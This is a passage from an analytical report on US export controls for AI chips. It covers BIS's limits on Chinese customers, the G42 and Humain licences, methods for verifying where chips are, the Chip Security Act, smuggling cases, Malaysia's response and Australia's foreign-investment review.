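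Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them, which fit in fewer than five NVL72 racks, would reach the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that calculates just as fast. Those chips total about 32 million TPP, so renting that many abroad would now need a licence. But a customer with 750 H100s would stay below the limit and could do the same amount of computing in about five months instead of two, so the limit would delay such training without preventing it.

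An operator also cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network, as one. It is less clear whether several small customers should be added together, because BIS refers to supplying "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, each is under the limit but the total is over it. A cautious operator would use the total, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on how the counting works.

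A licence may also become necessary after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Germany buys 5,000 H100s for German customers and later rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The owner or operator must get a licence for it, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that had such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". This sanction is odd because the chips may have arrived lawfully, and Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. It could still work, because operators that want more chips have a strong reason to avoid a dispute with BIS over the ones they already have.

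The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show shoppers or social-media users. BIS reasonably says these systems do not pose the same threat, but the chips that run them can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption will need to distinguish the two uses without reading its customer's data.

Whether a shipment needs a licence still depends partly on its destination. BIS again requires licences for shipments to countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, that it had placed in certain risk groups before the diffusion rule. It extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. Gayed says in the investment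 newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) that the first monthly reporting cycle began on 1 December.

| Chips go to a site in | Headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent | Is a licence needed for the shipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | No, unless Chinese customers will get more than 12 million TPP |
| Germany | China | Yes |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | Yes |
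| Malaysia | United States | No, but the exporter must report, and the limit on Chinese customers still applies |
| United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | United States | Yes |

The exemption for American companies relies on the buyer's nationality instead of a check of the site. An American cloud company has more to lose from a violation than a small reseller does, and American courts can reach it easily. But its building in Malaysia may use the same guards and maintenance contractors as a Malaysian-owned building next door that needs a licence.

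A headquarters test is also easier to satisfy than a test of beneficial ownership. A Singapore company in which Chinese investors hold 40 per cent may have neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in China. BIS still expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, but they must do so without the subpoenas and intelligence reports that CFIUS can use.

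BIS has probably also ended its old programme for pre-approved data centres. Gayed reports that BIS deleted it, and the rule amends the part of the regulations that contained it. If so, the United States has dropped its only standing requirement that foreign data centres keep inventory logs, while making their behaviour after delivery matter more. BIS can still require the logs in individual licences.

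There is also a gap inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents H100s in Texas, the chips have not been exported, so the new licence requirement probably does not apply. The House bill would be a firmer basis for controlling such access, and a later administration could not withdraw a statute by press release, the way BIS withdrew the diffusion rule.

### Gulf approvals: G42 and Humain

The United States has mostly negotiated with its largest Gulf buyers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements for the diffusion rule, including government-to-government deals and controls aimed at smuggling hotspots in Southeast Asia, and the United States ended up doing both.

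G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials and members of Congress had worried for years about its Chinese suppliers and investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as a condition of getting American chips, and it accepted limits on how it could use American technology. These commitments were part of a binding agreement between the two companies that the American and Emirati governments helped to shape.

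The number of chips involved grew quickly after President Trump visited the region in May 2025. G42 would build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain, which announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips the same week.

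The Commerce Department was slower to grant permission. On 19 November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which for G42 is about a third of one year's share under the reported agreement. G42's allotment would still fill about 486 NVL72 racks. Even if each chip had only the TPP of a B200, the total would be 1.26 billion, about 1.6 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed the entire UAE by default through 2027.

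The department said that both approvals, which together cover 70,000 advanced chips, depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements. It did not publish them, and the law generally keeps licence details confidential. Outsiders therefore know less about these terms than about what MineOne had to do with its 12 acres in Wyoming. They can't tell whether inspectors may arrive unannounced, which customers G42 must turn away, or what happens if the reported number of chips doesn't match the number installed.

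G42 has its own framework for handling advanced chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it presents as a controlled setting designed to meet American export-control and security requirements. Such a framework is sensible for a buyer because it turns licence conditions into daily procedures for staff, but it is still a promise by the party under inspection. If the Emirati state wanted something the framework forbade, G42's compliance officers would have to refuse a request from their own chairman's government.

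Microsoft, a private American company, offers a partial check on G42's compliance. It has a stake in G42, a seat on its board and a large business in the Emirates that depends on American licences. In November 2025 it said it had obtained licences in September to ship chips there equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. Microsoft would risk those licences if it ignored a violation at G42, but it also has a reason not to report one, because doing so would risk a valuable partnership.

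The general limit on Chinese customers, 12 million TPP, helps explain why the individual licence terms matter so much. If G42 installed all 35,000 chips, it would reach that limit by renting about 1 per cent of them to Chinese companies. Its licence conditions may well be tighter. Security conditions of this kind would not protect the site from drones like those that hit Amazon's data centres.

### Who verifies compliance

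BIS is responsible for verifying that a foreign site keeps to its terms, but it relies heavily on the companies it regulates. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they think the $450 million the administration requested from Congress for the agency for the 2027 financial year would not be enough. BIS has the authority to check licences against shipping papers and warehouse records, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

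Exporters do the first check, when they decide whether to sell. Nvidia and the companies that build servers are generally not liable for what a reseller's customer does later, unless they know that the reseller means to divert the chips. But under BIS's guidance, warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a company must not "self-blind" by avoiding information. One warning sign might be a new company with no website that orders 2,000 GPUs for a building without enough power to run them.

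The November rule moves much of the later checking to data-centre operators. Only the operator can see how much computing each customer uses, so BIS will rely mainly on the operator to count correctly and report honestly when a site passes 12 million TPP. The operator has a conflict of interest because it also earns rent from these customers. Banks have a similar conflict when they screen their own depositors for money laundering, and governments deal with it by sending in examiners and imposing very large fines. BIS can impose such fines, at least on paper, but it has far too few examiners.

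Independent auditors could fill some of that gap, and Avellar and Grunewald favour a system in which BIS accredits them. No such system exists yet. An auditor who visited every month would still need an accurate list of which chips should be there, so the logs from the 2024 programme would be worth keeping whatever happened to the rest of it. (Technical methods of confirming a chip's location could reduce the number of visits.)

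Enforcement abroad depends on what the violator still wants from the United States. American controls continue to apply after a chip leaves the country, which the government summarises as "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign reseller or cut it off from American goods without anyone else's consent, but the United States usually needs the local government's help to inspect the reseller's records or arrest its managers. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could therefore face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

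### Would strict conditions help Huawei?

Chip companies argue that every extra condition makes American equipment less attractive. A buyer who must admit foreign inspectors, disclose customers and worry about further rule changes may prefer a Chinese supplier who asks for none of this. The United States would then lose both the sale and its influence over the site. BIS accepted part of this argument when it withdrew the diffusion rule. The SIA (2026), the American chip industry's trade association, made a related point against a bill that would require security mechanisms on chips. It said that unproven features risked "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

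The SIA's members profit from selling more chips, but that doesn't make the association wrong. Eighteen months of uncertainty between the diffusion rule and its replacement must have been hard for anyone planning a data centre in Malaysia. A government that was once placed in the second tier may also want an alternative supplier, even if it never uses one.

Chinese suppliers have had few chips to offer as an alternative to American ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. The Emirates' reported agreement alone was for 500,000 a year. Using Huawei's chips may also be illegal. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a BIS warning, issued the day it withdrew the diffusion rule, that using certain Ascend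 chips could break American export controls and lead to fines or prison.

G42 is the best evidence that buyers will accept strict terms. It gave up its Chinese equipment and investments to get American chips. But G42 was rich, had close ties to the US government and was promised an enormous supply. A mid-sized operator in Indonesia that wants 1,000 chips must apply for a licence without a president negotiating for it, and may find a slower Chinese chip good enough.

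The argument is also stronger against some conditions than others. Country caps restricted honest buyers along with dishonest ones, because a data centre with perfect records could still find that its country had used up its allocation. An inventory log adds little work for an honest operator, which has to know where its chips are anyway. The rental limit falls somewhere in between. It does not affect an operator with no Chinese customers, but in Southeast Asia those customers may be the reason for building the data centre. Some of them will now look for Chinese chips. American suppliers would then lose sales, but the customers would also be left with slower equipment, which is the rule's purpose.

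## How can a government tell that the chips are still where they should be?

A year after G42's 35,000 chips reach Abu Dhabi, BIS will want to know whether they are still there. It can ask G42, read the shipping papers, send an inspector or measure how long a signal takes to travel to the chips and back. All of these methods need some help from the company that has the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks that BIS or private auditors could start using within about a year. Six concern where chips are, and four concern who buys them and for what purpose. They based the ratings on judgement, not on tests. The table covers the location checks, with two kinds of video inspection combined. It also includes seals and guarded gates, which arms inspectors have used for decades.

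| Tool | What a good result proves | Who must cooperate | Main cost | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | The documents agree about where the chips went | Seller, shipper and buyer | Staff time | Low |
| Visit and physical count | The chips were there that day | Site owner and host government | Inspectors and travel | High |
| Seals and guarded gates | Nobody has opened a rack or taken out a large load unnoticed | Site owner and host government | Permanent staff | Not rated |
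| Video inspection | Equipment that looks right is in the right building | Site owner | Cameras and auditors' time | Medium |
| Random recall of chips | The chosen chips were near enough to arrive on time | Site owner and a US embassy | Shipping, spare chips and secure storage | High |
| Signal timing | A working chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Chip manufacturer and site owner | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers | High |

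### Records and serial numbers

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Many others pass through a server manufacturer such as Super Micro or Dell, then a distributor, then one of many small resellers. To trace a chip, an auditor takes its serial number and checks whether the export licence, invoice, freight documents and warehouse log match. Software can do most of this work, so it is the cheapest check available.

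Document checks are also easy to defeat. A smuggler can forge a delivery record, and a foreign reseller may refuse to share its records. Avellar and Grunewald expect these checks to stop only fairly unsophisticated offenders.

Even accurate shipping records show only where a chip went first. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a central registry that lists every controlled chip with its serial number, current owner and approved site. Resellers abroad would have to report their sales to the registry. Some would not, but inspectors would still have a list to compare with the chips they find.

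### Inspectors in the server hall

BIS can make an end-use check before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived. Both kinds of check need the host government's consent. Under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list that makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days, it can start to cut the buyer off from most American technology. These penalties do little to deter a shell company that has already sold the chips.

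An inspector can check a random sample of the chips instead of all of them. If an operator with 35,000 chips has secretly sold 350, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the operator has sold only 35, the inspector would need to check about 2,900 for the same chance. Sampling works better here than in a search for doctored servers, because a single doctored server can do serious damage, while a smuggler usually has to take hundreds of chips to make the risk worthwhile.

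In 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Avellar and Grunewald recommend saving visits for high-risk exports.

Smugglers can also fool an inspector. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real machines, so they filled the site with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If the allegations are true, site visits deserve a "high" rating only when the inspector does more than read labels.

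A better test is to switch the equipment on. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which a chip can use to sign a random number that the inspector supplies. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica or a cheaper chip cannot produce the signature, even if its label and serial number look right.

### Seals, cameras and gates

A visit shows only what was there that day. A numbered seal on a rack covers the time between visits, because an inspector who finds it unbroken six months later knows that nobody has opened the rack. But operators open racks all the time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate a site with 35,000 chips would replace nearly 160 a year, so technicians would break a seal about three times a week for these replacements alone. Somebody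 would have to witness each repair, or the government would have to accept the operator's word for it.

Cameras can watch the racks between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that digitally sign their footage, each in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by another. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor could direct an employee around the building over a live video link and make unexpected requests, such as to hold up a code or open a particular server. The main worry is that AI-generated video is now good enough to replace a live picture. Video of a realistic replica would also appear genuine.

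Guarding the gate has a good precedent. From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty that banned certain missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The method suited missiles because they needed large vehicles. A loaded NVL72 rack weighs more than a tonne and would be hard to sneak past a guard, but a single H100 fits in a backpack. Guards would have to search everyone who left, and a large site may have thousands of people on it during construction.

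Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners send chips in for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They argue that this would not be a great burden because data centres already replace failed chips, but the replacement study covered A100s and H100s. In an NVL72, the GPUs come four to a tray, on boards that they share with other processors, so an owner might have to send a whole board. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could probably retrieve one chip before the deadline, but would struggle to keep doing it. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

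### Timing a signal

Location verification by signal delay uses the same secret key, but the inspector is a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number over the network, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which gives a limit:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a signal to a chip and receives the answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km if the whole route is ordinary fibre.

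The result gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server. If that distance is 1,000 km, the chip could be anywhere in a circle of about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Officials can shrink the area by timing the chip from several servers and finding where the circles overlap.

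In this test, a fast answer proves that a chip is near, but a slow answer doesn't show whether it is near or far. The network may be busy, or the owner may have added a delay on purpose.

For some countries, response times are precise enough to show that a chip is not in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to travel there and back at the speed of light, and about 20 in fibre. A data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can normally answer a Singapore server within a few milliseconds, which no chip in Hainan could do. Ruling out China is harder for chips in Hanoi, because the city is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a server in the city within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China completely.

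Smugglers can exploit a limit on response time that is set too high. If officials noticed that ordinary internet traffic between Hainan and Singapore took 40 milliseconds, they might accept anything under 30. A smuggler with a direct private fibre line could then answer from Hainan in a little over 20 milliseconds and pass. A limit of 13 milliseconds would prevent this. An attacker who took over the server could also report any response time.

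A chip that is switched off or in a crate sends no signal, so officials cannot tell whether a silent chip has failed, is waiting in a warehouse or has left the country. They would therefore discover a theft during shipping only when the chip missed its first expected check, and only if someone had recorded when that check was due. A chip diverted to China could run on a closed network and never respond to a foreign server again. BIS might learn from signal timing that the chip was missing, but this would not stop anyone from using it.

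The cost is small by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald put the chip software at under $1 million. Running the network of servers would cost about as much each year as one to four NVL72 racks. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using signal timing as a continuous first check, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong.

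Baker and colleagues were more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers the larger problem of checking how states use their chips. They describe six largely independent kinds of verification, from security features inside the chips to protection for whistleblowers, and find that governments could eventually combine them. But they warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Location is among the easier things to verify, because the check needs only a key, a clock and a network connection.

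### From optional software to the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their GPUs, including where they are. The company confirmed that it was developing location checks based on signal delay, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. The software is useful to honest owners but does almost nothing to stop smugglers, because they can choose not to install it.

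That changed on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines server data with signal delay. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is free.

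The requirement is a real advance, but Fleet Intelligence so far covers only a little over 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, including other manufacturers' products, so the tool covers about 0.5 per cent of them. The announcement also doesn't extend the requirement to American cloud companies or to foreign firms that buy chips for their own use.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require some form of tracking. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version in March 2026. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies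 export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to reveal illegal diversion as reliably as practicable.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections and company attestations as alternatives to a signal. The department would choose the mechanism, and that choice matters more than anything else in the bill, because a timed signal is at least a measurement, while an attestation is a promise from the company under suspicion. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, criticises the bill for requiring "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The criticism is sound, because an operator who knows the date can borrow or fake the missing equipment.

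The chip industry's trade association told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for the current generation of chips.

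In November the Chip Security Act was one of at least four bills on chip exports before Congress, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The defence bill was not yet law, but Congress passes one every year. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill.

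### How many chips have gone astray?

Nobody knows, and the published estimates are very wide. The best known is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work largely from press reports and assumptions about how much smuggling never comes to light. (Grunewald is also an author of the paper that rates the verification methods, so the two are not independent.)

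In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its rules that spring. If an eight-chip server cost about $500,000 on that market, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at the same pace. That is below the think tank's middle estimate but well within its range, and the newspaper gave its figure as a minimum.

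Another approach is to count the chips with no known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data, which links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of those owners have presumably done nothing wrong. The figures show how much smuggling could be taking place, but they are very weak evidence of how much is.

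Prosecutions give firmer evidence about individual cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia. In August US prosecutors charged two people in California over shipments to China worth tens of millions of dollars. In November they charged four more in Florida, alleging that 400 A100s had reached China through other Asian countries before agents stopped later shipments. In December the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in October in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

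The Super Micro case is much larger. It involves servers and technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If prosecutors prove even half of that, the low end of the think tank's range looks too low, although the two figures may not cover the same year.

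On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced another indictment. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) identifies the defendant as Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, who worked with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The indictment includes a photograph of Shao with one of the Super Micro defendants at an American manufacturer's office in January 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The photograph proves only that the two met, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

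The American cases of 2025 also show a limit of the Chip Security Act. In several of them, the defendants obtained the chips inside the United States and then sent them abroad. The act's March version covers chips that a company exports or moves between foreign owners, so it would not require tracking on chips sold within the United States. Manufacturers may well put the same software in every chip because that is simpler, but a domestic buyer could decline to use it.

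Officials would struggle to find smuggled chips once they are installed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but a 2,000-chip site could be inside an ordinary industrial building. In the late 1980s, the IAEA similarly missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq while inspecting the country's declared nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips from the factory is feasible because so few companies make them, but that finding small hidden sites is impractical.

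### Malaysia in November 2026

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. Smugglers won't apply for the permit, so customs officers need another way to notice that chips are leaving, which is difficult without a full record of what came in.

The question became urgent in early November 2026, after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority".

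Two days later Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. Anyone applying to build a data centre would disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari still had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for use in Malaysia.

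The government's tone had changed by 13 November. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that the trade ministry was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country and, if so, whether they had left legally. The ministry stressed that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant did not clear the company. It also said it was working closely with Singapore and the United States, but the evidence for that was thin. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said neither country had made a formal request, and Singapore had complained the day before that it received "limited information or assistance" from American officials in its own investigation in 2025.

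The proposed law would help an inspector compare the number of GPUs declared with the number in the building, provided operators had to update their figures and report serial numbers. It would help less with identifying the tenants. Malaysian rules do not make data centres name their end users, and people in the industry estimate that Chinese customers use about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Nvidia tells its cloud partners there to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent.

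*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Detecting such remote access requires checking usage records, because a count of the chips would not reveal it. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit that calculates how much computing each customer used from the number of chips, their speed, how busy they were and for how long. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, so the providers would also have to compare records.

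Lenders reacted faster than lawmakers. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose group is one of Nvidia's partners, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in a week. One banker said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". Data centres are a large part of investment in Malaysia, making up 43.9 per cent of what the country approved in the first half of 2026.

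The slowdown had other causes besides smuggling. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that investors already had doubts about the industry's financing and returns. The new American limits on Chinese customers came during the scandal, and Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that investors and lenders were reassessing projects that relied on those customers. Johari told operators to comply with the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and officials began preparing an advisory about blacklisted companies.

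### Backdoors, privacy and lost sales

Foreign buyers worry that if an American company can verify a chip's location, it may also be able to control the chip. China's regulator made a similar complaint about the H20. In principle, location verification doesn't require remote control, since the chip only has to sign a number and return it, and advanced chips can already sign data. A switch that disabled missing chips would be much more effective against smugglers, but Nvidia has warned that hackers could exploit such a kill switch. The case for tracking is stronger if location verification is kept separate from any kill switch. Buyers would still have to trust that the two were separate, so it helps that Nvidia said in 2025 that it planned to publish the code of its monitoring software.

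The strength of the privacy objection depends on what the software collects besides location. A data centre reveals little by proving it is within 300 km of Singapore, since its address is already on the shipping documents. Data on power use and workload are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out when a customer was training a large model. An allied military might object even to the location record if a private company in California kept it. Checking location requires only a signed reply and its timing, so a law could forbid manufacturers to demand anything more.

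Chip companies also fear that buyers will go elsewhere. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, answered in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They develop location-tracking technology and admit that they would profit, so their forecast deserves about as much trust as the chip industry's. Nvidia has now imposed tracking on some foreign customers, which is slightly better evidence, but it did so under heavy political pressure and no sales figures are available yet.

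Going without verification can also hurt honest developers. About half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres stalled in November, and some of the delayed developers probably had nothing to hide. With verification, those with existing sites could have shown their banks months of signed replies from the chips there, although the banks would still have asked who was renting the chips.

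## How do other countries review ownership and location?

Signed replies from the chips in a Malaysian data centre would show a bank where the chips are, but not who owns the building or what is next to it. Australia, the United Kingdom and India have laws that cover both ownership and location, though none uses a public list of bases and distances like the American one. Australia requires some foreign companies to get approval before they start a business. British ministers can examine almost any purchase, even by a British buyer. India mostly checks investors from the countries it borders.

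| | Australia | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | A foreign person starts a "national security business" or buys about 10 per cent of one, or acquires defence or intelligence land | Anyone buys more than 25 per cent of certain businesses in 17 sensitive sectors | The investor or its beneficial owner comes from a country that borders India |
| Does it cover greenfield projects? | Often | Only through the purchase or lease of land or other assets | Only for investors from those countries |
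| Does closeness to a defence site count? | Yes, case by case | Yes, case by case | Mainly in building and airfield rules |
| Who decides? | The Treasurer | A Cabinet Office minister | The central government, with security clearance from the Home Ministry |
| Main remedies | Conditions, prohibition, forced sale | The same, and some unapproved deals are void | Refusal, conditions, fines |

### Australia: approval before opening

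Foreign investors in Australia must notify the Treasurer before they take certain steps, as the Australian Government's *Guidance Note 7 Business Investments* (2026) explains. The Treasurer, a senior minister, takes advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board but makes the decision alone. The law presumes that an investment should go ahead unless it would harm the national interest or national security. The Australian Government's *Australia’s Foreign Investment Policy* (2026) says that the Treasurer approves the overwhelming majority of investments.

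Australia's Treasurer has 30 days to decide once the investor has paid a fee. The Treasurer can add 90 days by writing to the investor and another 90 by publishing an order, for a maximum of 210 days unless the investor agrees to wait longer. The CFIUS limit is 120 days, though CFIUS cases can restart.

Australia differs most from the American system in how it treats greenfield projects. Under the Australian Government's *Guidance Note 8 National Security* (2023), a foreign person must get approval before starting a national security business, as well as before buying into one. A foreign company building its own new data centre could therefore need approval, whereas CFIUS would have no takeover to review.

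In Australia, most data centre and cloud businesses count as national security businesses, according to the law firm Allens' guide *Navigating the six key issues affecting data centre investment and operation*. They usually qualify through the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers businesses that commercially store or process data mainly for governments or for operators of other critical infrastructure that entrust them with important data. A data centre can also qualify by storing classified information.

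These grounds fit an AI compute facility less well than an ordinary data centre. A campus that only trains models for one AI developer may hold no government data and no records from a bank or power company. It could be the largest computing site in the country and still fall outside the definition. The Treasurer could review it in other ways, but the company might not have to seek approval first.

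Expansion is another weak point. In one official example, a foreign-owned gas storage business doubles its daily capacity and passes the threshold for a national security business. It doesn't need approval, because it is expanding its existing activity rather than starting a new business. By the same reasoning, a foreign company that already runs a critical data centre in Sydney might be able to build a much larger one in Queensland without being treated as starting a new business, though it may still need approval to buy the land.

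Australia's threshold for reviewing purchases is lower than most of the American ones. According to the law firm Macpherson Kelley, a foreign investor needs approval for a stake of at least 10 per cent in a national security business, or a smaller stake that brings influence or control, whatever the size of the deal. The firm lists storing data in Australia, accepting audits and appointing Australian directors among the typical conditions. These are similar to the terms of an American mitigation agreement.

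An investor is excused if public information and reasonable inquiries would not have revealed that the business qualified. This is fair to honest buyers, but data centre operators seldom disclose that they serve intelligence agencies. Under the guidance, investors should keep evidence of their checks.

### No map of forbidden zones

Australian law treats land as national security land if the Defence Department owns or occupies it, or if an intelligence agency is publicly known to have an interest in it. In one official example, a foreign company that wants to buy an office building in Perth must notify the Treasurer because the national criminal intelligence agency rents three floors there. A foreign-owned burger chain that leases a shop at Brisbane Airport does not have to notify the Treasurer, as long as no intelligence work takes place in the part it leases.

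In Australia, land next to a base is not national security land. In 2023 the Australian Government said it was still working out when land close to its facilities posed a risk. The 2026 policy lists "proximity to sensitive Australian Government facilities" as a ground for greater scrutiny and warns of longer waits, but it gives no distance and names no sites.

Suppose Meridian Compute, the Singaporean developer from the earlier example, wanted farmland a mile from an Australian air base. Meridian could not look up the base on a list and measure. If it bought without notifying anyone, and no other rule required approval, the Treasurer could still "call in" the purchase for review up to ten years later. (The Australian Government's *National security* web page gives no ten-year limit and says that the power lasts as long as the investment is in foreign ownership. The 2026 policy says ten years.)

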